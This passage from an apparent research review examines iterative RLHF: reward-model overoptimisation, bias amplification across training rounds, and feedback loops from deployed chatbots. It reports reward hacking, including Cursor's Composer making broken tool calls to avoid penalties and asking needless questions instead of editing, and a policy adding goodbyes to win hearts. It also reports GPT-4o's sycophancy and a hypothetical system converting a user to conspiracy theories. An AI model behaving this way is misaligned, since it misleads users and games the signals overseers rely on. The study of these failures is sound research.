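In the first round, the policy overoptimised so badly that its gold score dropped below zero once its KL divergence from the original policy passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original kept positive gold scores even at high divergence, whichever comparisons their reward models used. With pooling, the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed from round to round. The gains became small after about three rounds.

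Average scores can hide errors on the highest-scoring responses, which influence the policy most. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of the two models' scores, after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. In every round, the distributions moved further apart once the policy had gone far from its starting point, and they did so fastest in the first round. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds under every design.

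*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had predicted that repeated rounds would reduce only one of two forms of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable when people optimise for it. They would reduce the extremal form, in which the relationship between score and quality breaks down for responses unlike those in the training data. New comparisons of such responses can repair this. The regressional form would remain, in which choosing high scores also selects for responses that the reward model happens to overrate. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a response that scores two points above average is on average only one point better.

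### Why pooling comparisons helps

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* defines the usual training loop as one that pools comparisons, adding each round's to all the earlier ones. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, pooling helped most at moderate KL divergences, between about 50 and 200.

Their results suggest that newer comparisons and larger numbers of comparisons both help. Reward models trained only on the latest round prevented the collapse with 1,000 comparisons, the same number as in the first round, so this benefit must come from using newer responses. Training on 1,000 comparisons sampled from all the rounds did only slightly better than training on the latest round alone, so most of pooling's further advantage probably comes from having 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round. The study didn't train a reward model on 4,000 comparisons of the original policy's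 responses, which would have shown how much quantity helps on its own.

Quantity matters because chance errors shrink as mixed pairs accumulate, as in the earlier example of two equally good styles.

Old comparisons also remain relevant when the policy restarts each round, because its initial responses resemble those from the first round. As in the earlier example about length, a reward model refitted only to overlong answers learns that shorter is better, and could make a restarted policy's short answers even shorter. Pooling keeps the first round's evidence that answers can be too short, if the reward model is flexible enough to fit both patterns. However, training the reward model takes more compute with every round.

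### Combining reward models from different rounds

Developers can also keep each round's reward model and combine them. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the models' scores and using the lowest score. They also tried averaging the models' weights into a single network, which takes less compute to run than a whole ensemble.

With the smaller reward models, none of these methods matched pooling. Averaging the scores gave no significant gain over using the latest reward model alone, and averaging the weights made a noticeable difference only at moderate KL divergences. With the 160-million-parameter reward models, using the average or the lowest score worked much better and came close to pooling by the fourth round.

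The two-style example suggests one reason to prefer pooling comparisons to averaging reward models. If style A wins seven of ten mixed pairs in the first round and five of ten in each of the next three, averaging the four models' gaps gives 0.21 and pooling the comparisons gives 0.20. The results differ more when mixed pairs are scarce. If the second round contains only one mixed pair and A wins it, the best-fitting gap for that round is infinite, and a simple average weights that round's model as heavily as the first round's. Pooling the two rounds gives A eight wins in eleven, for a gap of 0.98.

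The reward model's size may also determine whether retraining corrects errors. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) found in small-scale tests that retraining was particularly likely to reinforce a reward model's errors when the model was too simple to represent true quality.

### Policies that don't recover

Wolf and colleagues got their worst results when they carried the policy over from one round to the next. That policy overoptimised in the first two rounds, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted each round but sampled their comparisons in the same way kept improving. The researchers attribute the failure to a loss of variety during the long training.

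This is evidence that an early error can persist in the policy, and the second round's decline suggests that the error can also get worse. The decline doesn't show that the reward model's own error grew. Part of it may reflect more total optimisation, because the KL penalty's reference moved along with the policy.

A compromise is to start each round partway between the last round's starting weights and its final weights:

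new start = (1 − η) × last start + η × last trained policy

Setting η to 1 carries the policy over completely, while setting it to 0 restarts it from the original. With an intermediate value, the average gold score improved steadily across rounds, especially with the larger reward model, but remained lower than with restarting. The runs that had overoptimised most severely also didn't recover. Wolf and colleagues think an intermediate value might match or beat restarting after more rounds, since restarting discards what the policy has learned and limits how far it can improve.

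### What a perfectly consistent evaluator leaves out

Wolf and colleagues used one fixed model to supply every label and added no label noise in any experiment, including those in the appendices. Their results therefore address whether a reward model's early overfitting survives later rounds, but not whether human evaluators' errors average out.

The gold model also measured the policies' final quality, so its labels were correct by definition. Correction here therefore means that the reward model moved closer to the gold model's preferences. If the gold model had scored lists higher for no good reason, a reward model that learned to do the same would have counted as improved.

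Random errors would probably slow this process without reversing it. If evaluators flipped 20% of their labels, 1,000 comparisons of nearly equal responses would be about as informative as 360 clean ones. Four pooled rounds would then be equivalent to about 1,440 clean comparisons, still more than the 1,000 in one clean round. This estimate assumes that the reward model averages out the flips, but a model that makes five passes over the data may memorise many of them instead.

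### Larger models and human labels

*CharacterFlywheel* describes a much larger case with human evaluators. Between January 2024 and April 2025, Meta developed 15 versions of a social chatbot based on a model with 70 billion parameters. The process resembled the most successful one in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. Meta trained reward models on all the comparisons collected up to that point and started each version again from Llama 3.1, although it also trained each version on high-scoring answers from a pool of candidate models.

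Retraining helped the reward models predict evaluators' choices in new batches of comparisons. On comparisons of responses in existing conversations, the models were right only 56% to 62% of the time on later batches they hadn't yet trained on. Once the developers added a batch to the training data, accuracy on it rose to between 72% and 74%. Performance on older batches didn't drop, which the developers attribute to keeping their instructions to evaluators consistent.

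There was much less evidence that new labels corrected the reward models' judgements of old responses. Accuracy on the September 2024 batch rose only from 72.5% to 74.2% after three more batches. For comparisons that evaluators made during their own chats with the model, it rose from 60.8% to 64.4%. Evaluators' inconsistency limits how high accuracy can go, so these figures may understate the improvement.

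The chatbot also recovered from a bad round. The reward model preferred version 12 to its predecessor 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but only 43.7% of the time on internal ones. In a test with users, one measure of engagement barely changed and another fell by 2.9%. The developers concluded that the policy had overfitted the reward model. Version 12 also used far too many emojis. The developers then aimed to keep the reward model's preference for each new version below 65%, and changed the evaluators' guidelines and the mix of training data. Engagement and emoji use both improved in later versions.

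New labels alone may not have been enough for this recovery, since the developers noticed the problem and intervened. The process had no control group without retraining, and it was aimed at engagement, which isn't the same as quality.

To study disagreement between evaluators, the Meta team had three people label each comparison, then trained reward models either on the unanimous comparisons or on one randomly chosen label for each comparison. When tested on unanimous comparisons, the models reached 70.9% and 71.0% accuracy respectively, up from 66.8% without this training. When they were tested on single random labels, accuracy rose by at most 1.2 percentage points, so noise in the test labels hid most of the improvement. A reward model can evidently learn from inconsistent labels, but this experiment covered only one round.

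*Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested pooling and restarting on a preference dataset that favoured an unwanted bias. After each round, the best-performing policy generated four responses to each of 2,560 new prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked them. In the early rounds, training quickly pushed the share of biased responses towards 100%. Later rounds suppressed the bias, but the policy's win rate also improved less.

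The bias weakened, unexpectedly, because almost all of the policy's responses had become biased by then. Most new comparisons therefore contained two biased responses and did not train the reward model to favour the bias. Adding them to the pool reduced the proportion of comparisons in which only the preferred response was biased. A shortage of mixed pairs protects an early error when new labels would contradict it. Here the labels supported the error, so the shortage helped to weaken it.

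## Evidence that new rounds amplify errors

New comparisons correct an early error only if evaluators reject the responses that reflect it. If evaluators, or a model used in their place, keep choosing responses with the unwanted feature, each round reinforces it. Researchers have produced this kind of amplification in several ways, though often without any evaluator making a mistake.

### Length and formatting in iterative DPO

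Even a single round of preference training can lengthen answers. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that policies trained with DPO wrote answers that were, on average, significantly longer than both the preferred and the rejected answers in their training data. Training had extended a preference for length beyond the typical lengths evaluators had compared. Answers grew longer as β decreased.

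*AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that repeating the training made answers even longer, while also raising benchmark scores. In each round, the latest model wrote new responses, a fixed ranking model called PairRM picked the best and worst, and DPO trained on the pair. Part of the increase in length didn't depend on repetition, since replacing other models' responses with the policy's own within a single round raised the average from 1,623 to 2,198 characters. Shen and colleagues suspect the DPO loss is responsible, because it forces the policy to separate its own responses even though they are so alike that PairRM has trouble ranking them. Stronger base models generally had less of a problem with length.

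In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) labelled new responses with scores implied by the policy itself instead of using an outside evaluator. In the first round, the preferred responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, although the two were about equally long in the original dataset. They argue that the next round of training reinforces the long responses and makes the policy's answers even longer, but their figures on answer length come from one round and don't measure that growth. A length penalty that evened out the lengths of preferred and rejected responses cut the policy's average answer from 2,570 to 2,109 characters and improved its length-adjusted win rate. Doubling the penalty cut the average to 876 characters and lost most of the improvement.

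Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest comparison between training in rounds and one-off training in *From Lists to Emojis*. They deliberately biased a reward model by adding pairs of responses that were identical except for formatting, with the formatted one always marked as preferred. When these pairs made up only 0.7% of the data, the reward model preferred the version with a list 77.5% of the time, up from 51%.

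Zhang and colleagues used a reward model biased towards bold text and lists to train policies with DPO, either on 60,000 prompts at once or in three rounds of 20,000. After one round, the policy trained in rounds used bold text and lists about as often as the policy trained on all 60,000 prompts at once, but after the third it used them considerably more. The researchers attribute this to the policy finding more ways to exploit the bias as it keeps generating new responses.

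The reward model stayed the same throughout, so the growth was in the policy's behaviour, not in the reward model's error. Zhang and colleagues also made each round's policy the reference for the next, which applies the same reward gap repeatedly, as in the carry-over example with a constant 55% lean.

### When better answers share an irrelevant feature

Correct labels can also produce a biased reward model, because they don't record why the evaluator chose a response. If a policy's good explanations of why bread goes stale are usually lists and its poor ones are usually plain prose, an evaluator who judges only the content will still mostly choose lists.

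*Alignment Tampering* tested this with a policy whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI". GPT-4.1 ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst responses to each prompt formed a comparison. Only the preferred response contained the word in 41.2% of comparisons, and only the rejected response did in 0.12%. When just one of the two responses contained the word, it was therefore the preferred one 99.7% of the time.

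Given two responses with similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. The reward model trained on its labels scored the response with the word higher in 76.9% of such pairs, by an average of 0.61. If the word had been the only difference between responses in the training data, the best-fitting gap would have been 5.8, so the reward model had attributed most of the difference to other features. But reinforcement learning used a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), with which a gap of just 0.01 multiplies the odds of a response by about 22,000 at the optimum. The share of answers containing the word rose from 19% to 100%.

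Human evaluators produced a similar imbalance. Twenty people picked the best and worst of four responses for a total of 993 prompts. In 36.1% of cases, only the best response contained the word, and in 1.3%, only the worst did.

The effect was especially large in best-of-N sampling when the link between quality and the word held for every kind of prompt:

| Candidates to choose from | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
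|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected answers containing "AI" | 45.4% | 65.0% | 81.6% | 93.6% | 97.2% |

If the reward model had scored every response with the word above every response without it, the share would have been 70% with two candidates and 91% with four. The actual shares were fairly close to these limits.

A smaller difference in quality had a smaller effect. When responses containing the word were only slightly better, the share rose from 11.0% to 33.2% with sixteen candidates. When the two kinds of response were about equally good, the share didn't rise. In that case, responses containing the word lost more mixed pairs than they won, which fits GPT-4.1's mild preference against the word.

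Replacing the reward model didn't solve the problem. The researchers tried four reward models that had never seen this policy's responses, and all four scored the version without the word higher when the content was similar. Best-of-N sampling still selected more answers with the word, because those answers were better. One of the four models gave answers with the word an average score of 6.4, compared with −0.1 for answers without it. A reward model can thus score the word correctly and still increase its use if the policy rarely writes a good answer without it.

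To separate this effect from the reward model's own mistake, the researchers used reward models trained on the biased comparisons to train two other policies, in which quality and the word had no such link. The share of answers containing the word rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other, so the mistaken reward had some effect by itself, but much less than in the original policy. The comparison is rough because the policies came from different base models and the researchers measured these two when their win rates were highest.

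The researchers used fine-tuning to create the link between quality and the word, and they leave open whether ordinary training would produce a link as strong. Weaker links between quality and other features are common. For example, among the legal documents that Yang and colleagues tested, the better ones tended to be longer.

### Why the bias weakened over five rounds

In the five-round version of this experiment, mentioned earlier, the bias took over in the early rounds and weakened later, once most new comparisons contained two biased responses. The rise began to slow in the fourth round. By then the pooled comparisons had changed considerably:

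| Comparisons used in round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the preferred response has the word | 41.2% | 28.5% | 22.5% | 18.3% | 16.9% |
| Both responses have it | 3.1% | 34.4% | 49.7% | 59.4% | 64.5% |
| Only the rejected response has it | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.04% |

Each round after the first added 2,560 comparisons, so these percentages can be converted to approximate counts. The first batch contained about 2,110 comparisons in which only the preferred response had the word, and the second added about 80. The number in which only the rejected response had it stayed at about six over all five rounds, so the new labels contained almost no evidence against the word.

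This diluted the bias but did not contradict it. Responses containing the word still won over 99% of mixed pairs in the fifth round, so a reward model that fitted those pairs exactly would have favoured the word as strongly as before. But mixed pairs were now a much smaller part of the training data, and the reward model could lower its loss more by learning which response was preferred when both contained the word.

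The policy's win rate also improved more slowly in the fifth round, which suggests that the later reward model hadn't learned to reward good answers independently of the word. It may simply have pushed the restarted policy less strongly towards the better answers, which also contained the word.

The experiment therefore supports only part of the claim that errors compound. A feature that evaluators didn't want came to dominate the policy within one round, but later rounds didn't strengthen it.

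### Reward models meant to ignore irrelevant features

*Alignment Tampering* also tested three reward-modelling methods that might have prevented this. InfoRM limits how much information about a response the reward model can use, so that the model keeps mainly what helps predict the label. WARM averages the weights of several reward models. RRM adds comparisons between an answer to the prompt and an answer to a different prompt, so that irrelevant features appear more evenly among preferred and rejected responses.

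| Method | Prefers the version with "AI" when content is similar | Highest share of answers with "AI" after reinforcement learning | Win rate reached against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 59% | 64% |
| WARM | 96.8% | 100% | Over 90% |
| RRM | 62.6% | 67% | 70% |

None of the three methods, InfoRM, RRM and WARM, separated answer quality from the presence of the word. InfoRM and RRM limited both the bias and the improvement in quality. WARM allowed a large improvement but did not limit the bias. In best-of-N sampling, the share of answers containing the word rose by nearly the same amount under all three.

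InfoRM keeps the word because the word helps predict the labels. WARM averages models that all learn from the same comparisons, so they share a mistake that averaging can't remove. RRM's enlarged dataset weakens the link between the word and preferred responses, but still favors the word. The word appeared only in the preferred response in 10.3% of comparisons and only in the rejected one in 4.1%, a ratio of 2.5 to 1 instead of more than 300 to 1.

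### Models trained on their predecessors' outputs

Traits might also grow when each model learns from the one before it. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, where "idempotent" means that repeating an operation has no further effect. They gave language models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and cynicism about human nature, and trained each new model on its predecessor's outputs. Another model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. They counted a run as amplification if the score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than that of the first model with the trait.

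Supervised training, in which a model imitates the outputs, mostly kept traits stable or let them fade. When the outputs were free-form documents, only 12 of 270 runs amplified a trait. With chat responses, amplification depended on tiny details. Superstitious optimism grew in some runs that began with 24 example responses, but fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle when the researchers used 26.

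Roe and colleagues also reran runs that had shown amplification, with new random seeds. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs that kept the same first model, but in only one of 170 that retrained it. Amplification often ruined the responses too. For example, one model scored nearly the maximum for superstitious optimism by writing little except lucky emojis.

DPO, by contrast, could amplify traits. In the main version, each comparison after the first cycle paired a response from the newest model, marked as preferred, with one from the original model. When each cycle started from the previous cycle's model and also used it as the reference, superstitious optimism and a mystical, effusive style grew under a wide range of settings, in some runs to an extreme. Cynicism grew moderately, and a tendency to give bad advice, such as putting a whole bonus into one start-up, barely grew. Traits also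 grew when the rejected responses came from the newest model's predecessor instead of the original model. The responses mostly stayed coherent, although in some runs the sentences became very short.

Traits mostly didn't grow when each cycle restarted from the original model. The one exception used a large dataset and a learning rate that stayed high throughout training, and even there the score stopped rising after the second cycle. This agrees with Wolf and colleagues' finding that restarting was more reliable.

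A model trained by imitation usually copies its target imperfectly. DPO also pushes the policy away from the rejected response, which shows less of the trait, so the policy can move past the model it is learning from. These pushes add up when each round starts from the previous round's weights instead of restarting from the same point. Roe and colleagues found no significant amplification when they carried over the weights in supervised training on documents, so carry-over alone wasn't enough. In their DPO experiments, they updated the starting weights and the reference model together, so the results can't be used to determine how much each contributed.

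In these comparisons, a fixed rule marked the newest model's response as preferred, however strange it had become, and no evaluator judged quality. The experiment therefore represents evaluators who always favour the latest model's habits. People might accept a little more optimism each time but reject an answer about "the golden thread" when they had asked for practical advice. Roe and colleagues acknowledge that users may stop preferring a trait once it becomes extreme. They used small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait, so the results may not apply to large-scale training.

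### Suppressing one bias can strengthen another

Developers can penalise a growing bias in the next round, but the penalty can create a new problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with an existing reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token (a word or piece of a word). As they increased the penalty, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they were before training, so the penalty caused both changes.

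One likely reason is that expressing doubt makes an answer longer. At the strongest length penalty, adding a twelve-token remark that the answer might be wrong lowered the reward by 0.96 points. Lamparth and colleagues point out that reward models already tend to favour confidence, so the penalty and the reward model both discouraged expressing doubt. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, which suggests the policy hadn't broadly lost knowledge.

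Length may also be linked to other biases. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses to Reddit posts in which users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. After adjusting for the model and the post, responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophancy, although the training experiment found no significant increase in it.

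*From Lists to Emojis* reports a similar case, in which other researchers had retrained a reward model to remove several known biases. The original model scored the version with bold text higher in 95.5% of matched pairs and the version with a list higher in 68.5%. After retraining, the figure for bold text fell to 77.5%, but the figure for lists rose to 84%.

Ordinary tests of a reward model can miss these changes. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method that estimates how scores depend on length and subtracts the effect. Across one whole test set, the method cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But it overcorrected among responses to the same prompt. Four of the five reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher, and in three of these four the correlation was stronger than before.

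Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects. This holds even if the testers know the true quality of every response. The same reward model can push different starting policies towards different responses, and the test set may contain none of them. Developers can tell the outcomes apart by training a policy and measuring its true quality along with its other biases. Among 30 published works on reducing such biases, they found none that reported all the necessary evidence.

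They warn that each round of refining a reward model may shift a bias that the next round has to correct. Their experiments covered only one correction at a time, so the results show how a new error can begin, but not that such errors grow over successive rounds.

### Which growth came from evaluators' errors

Only some of this amplification began with mistaken judgements:

| Experiment | Source of the labels or reward | Main cause of the growth |
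|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Reward model trained on deliberately biased labels | Mistaken labels, which training in rounds exploited further |
| Shen and colleagues | Fixed ranking model | Possibly the ranking model's bias, the DPO loss or both |
| Chen and colleagues | The policy's own implied scores | A length bias in those scores |
| *Alignment Tampering* | GPT-4.1, with a check by human evaluators | Correct labels for responses in which quality and an irrelevant feature went together |
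| Roe and colleagues | A rule favouring the newest model | The rule, combined with carry-over |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Existing reward model with a length penalty | The developers' correction |

Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence that evaluators' errors can lead to growing misbehaviour, because they know which labels were wrong. However, they planted those errors and made them all favour the same formatting. Shen and colleagues' ranking model and Chen and colleagues' self-scoring policy are also evaluators in a broad sense, but neither study isolates a labelling error as the cause of misbehaviour growing from round to round.

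None of the experiments began with people who judged the same material inconsistently, and none showed a reward model's error growing as developers refitted it to new human labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) traces mathematically how a systematic shift in evaluators' judgements could enter the reward model and then change the policy. The size of the effect depends on how strongly the reward model favours the affected feature across all the policy's responses, which researchers would have to measure.

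## Feedback loops through the users of deployed chatbots

Paid annotators judge whatever responses developers give them, while a chatbot's users choose whether to react and usually go by their immediate impression of a reply. Selective feedback and reliance on immediate impressions can both bias the labels in every round. Months of using the chatbot may also change what people like, which matters because a reward model's own error keeps growing only if evaluators' choices respond to the policy.

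### Ratings that users volunteer

Users often rate a single response, for instance with a thumbs-up, instead of choosing between two. Developers can then train a reward model to predict how likely that reaction is. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, using the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people give to Meta's AI assistant. Only about 0.1% of the assistant's messages receive one, so the researchers raised the share of positive examples in their training data to 10%. This multiplies the predicted odds of a heart by about 111 for every response. The rebalancing gives the reward model more to learn from but doesn't correct for when people choose to react.

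Users often gave hearts as they ended a conversation. Suppose farewells receive a heart 0.5% of the time and other replies 0.1%, only because people react when they leave. If the reward is the log-odds of a heart, farewells score 1.6 higher, and with β = 0.25 the best policy multiplies the odds of a farewell by more than 600. Han and colleagues saw something similar when they optimized too strongly for hearts, and the policy began to add needless goodbyes such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

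Three policies were trained on the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. Adding a reward for predicted hearts with a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of real hearts by 9.7% in a live test, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. Helpfulness scores fell in both cases, and fell more with the larger weight. The reward model for hearts also tended to give appropriate refusals lower scores, since users rarely give hearts to refusals.

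The reward model predicted users' behaviour very accurately. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, which developers hadn't trained to earn hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real hearts. But a reward model that predicts reactions this well can still reward the wrong thing, and a live test that counts the same reactions won't reveal the problem.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

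OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

OpenAI trains each update by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to the chatbot's memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

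Changes that each look harmless can add up to a large one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a flattering answer initially scores 0.7 below a plain one, β is 0.2, and the reference policy flatters 20% of the time. Training then reduces flattery to under 1%. If one change raises the flattering answer's relative score by 0.3, the share rises only to 3%, which testers might miss. After three such changes, the flattering answer scores 0.2 above the plain one, and the share rises to 40%.

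Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small group of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' response. It began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

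*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with employees. OpenAI had tested several candidates, and users preferred the one it released and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that this version flattered users too readily and did too much to prolong conversations. Restoring the previous version, from March, didn't fully solve the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the "last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. OpenAI kept that version to preserve its improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

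The A/B test failed because it had the same bias as the training signal. It measured thumbs ratings, choices between responses and patterns of use, all of which can favour flattery. A larger test would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion, as with the hurried evaluators who mistake length for thoroughness. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

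A new signal with an existing bias is enough to explain the April update, without errors compounding over rounds. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, gives some evidence of a longer loop. ChatGPT prompted users to choose between two responses millions of times a day, and OpenAI relied heavily on these choices to train GPT-4o. Because the model was popular, engineers kept using them for later updates, although some staff warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

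One would expect two sycophantic versions in a row if errors were growing, but also if users' taste for flattery stayed the same and each update optimised for it a little harder. Neither news report measures sycophancy from update to update or shows that users' choices came to favour it more.

Users can also influence the next model without supplying any labels. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which it described as less effusively agreeable. Many users complained that it was cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In December he told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to the same Journal report. OpenAI said it had by then adjusted its training to keep such signals from becoming too powerful.

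### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

The developers of Meta's social chatbot used user signals more cautiously. *CharacterFlywheel* covers seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it. In week-long A/B tests, every later version except version 12, the overfitted release described earlier, increased both of the team's measures of engagement. Breadth, which is how regularly people used the chatbot, rose by up to 8.8%. Depth, which is how much people used it if they used it at all, rose by up to 19.4%.

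The main reward came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two responses. The team also trained models to predict user signals, such as a thumbs-up or whether someone would continue the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, these models largely agreed with the main reward model about which versions were better. The developers nevertheless found several reasons not to use them as rewards in reinforcement learning:

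- Users often rate a final answer but not the clarifying question that led to it, so the models favoured long answers over questions.
- Thumbs-ups cluster at the end of conversations, where thanks and flattery are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings varies between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can predict ratings from the topic without judging the response.
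- The models gave too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed earlier in the conversation.

Comparisons largely avoid the last two problems because both responses follow the same conversation. After version 12 failed, the team used the user-signal models only to help choose good responses for the policy to imitate.

Annotators can have superficial preferences too, so the developers filtered comparisons by how much the two responses differed in length and number of emojis. The filter leaves fewer pairs from which a reward model could learn to favor emojis. It also removes some pairs in which annotators might reject a response for having too many, so it can prevent a bias but is less useful for correcting one. The developers also tracked these features in preferred and rejected responses and in the policy's output after each stage of training, but emoji use still spiked in versions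 11 and 12.

Part of the cause may lie outside the reward model. In one experiment, the developers removed all emojis from responses before scoring them, yet the average number per response rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the policy was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. If so, habits could spread without any labeling errors, because one version's emojis remain in the conversations used as prompts for the next. But the reward model may have given higher scores to the cheerful wording that tends to accompany emojis, which could also explain the increase.

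Avoiding recent conversations would reduce engagement. When the team trained the same model on prompts from the latest version's conversations, engagement depth was 10.6% higher and breadth 1.6% higher than with prompts from earlier versions' conversations. The team therefore still uses recent conversations, but cleans the prompts and monitors the results. Since version 12, it has also treated a large difference between the reward model's evaluations of internal conversations and of users' conversations as a warning of overfitting.

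Engagement was the team's goal, so higher engagement doesn't show that users were better off. People might talk to a chatbot more because it is good company or because they find it hard to stop. Some abilities declined while others improved. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it was built on, but the rate at which the chatbot broke its character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Not all the growth in engagement came from better responses. Letting the chatbot generate images on request increased breadth by 1.7% in version 9.

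### A coding assistant with a new version every five hours

Much faster loops are now possible. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses to the version they are using. It reports that Cursor can release an updated model as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in users' code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

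However, the policy twice learned to exploit missing feedback. Composer edits files and runs programs by issuing commands called tool calls. The developers originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so the policy could avoid a penalty for failing a difficult task by making a broken call. Training made such calls more common until the developers began counting them as failures. Later, the policy learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The reward never made asking more questions a disadvantage, so the rate of edits would have kept falling steeply if the developers hadn't noticed the decline and changed the reward.

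This is a clear case of behaviour growing over successive updates to a deployed product, but it came from the rules for turning users' actions into rewards, not from inconsistent or mistaken judgements by the users.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is easier to catch with real users than in simulations, because people trying to get work done won't tolerate it for long. That is plausible for code that doesn't run, but less reassuring for flattery, which users may enjoy without noticing the problem. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that their argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want.

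### Approval of potentially harmful conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, provide evidence on which failures users penalise. They looked for conversations in which Anthropic's chatbot Claude could distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a user's story of persecution or writing every message the user sends to a romantic partner. Severe cases were rare among the 1.5 million conversations studied. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000.

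In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The share was also above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. But it was far below average when they had acted on the chatbot's advice, or accepted its value judgements, in ways they seemed to regret. Users can therefore supply corrective labels for harm they recognise, but they may reward a response that misled them because they believe it.

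Each rating covered a whole conversation, so the data don't show how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. A reward model also doesn't necessarily inherit users' apparent preference. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They used it to select from up to 32 candidate responses to each of 360 artificial prompts. Selecting from more candidates did not substantially change the share of potentially disempowering responses. The model that classified the responses was noisy, and the researchers warn that the true effect may be even smaller than they measured.

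The share of rated conversations with these risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025, and Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine why. One possibility is that better models changed who gives feedback. Suppose 950 of 1,000 ratings concern ordinary mistakes and 50 concern emotional conversations. If a new version halves the mistakes and the ratings they prompt, the emotional share rises from 5% to about 9.5%, even though users haven't become more emotional. A reward model trained on the new ratings would then learn more from emotional conversations.

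### Users whose preferences change

A policy can also change the people who judge it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show why training might encourage this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he rates each later exposure at +100. Three exposures therefore total +100. If doing nothing scores 0, a system that maximises his ratings over time will convert him against his original wishes.

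Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would prevent this, but if he already believed in conspiracy theories, the system would keep showing them to him. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each one either risked unwanted influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable action.

Many chatbots have less incentive to change their users than the system in this example. *CharacterFlywheel*'s reinforcement learning, for instance, optimises one response at a time, so it doesn't directly reward making a user easier to please next month. Users' tastes may still shift as a side effect, and the next round's labels will then reflect the shift.

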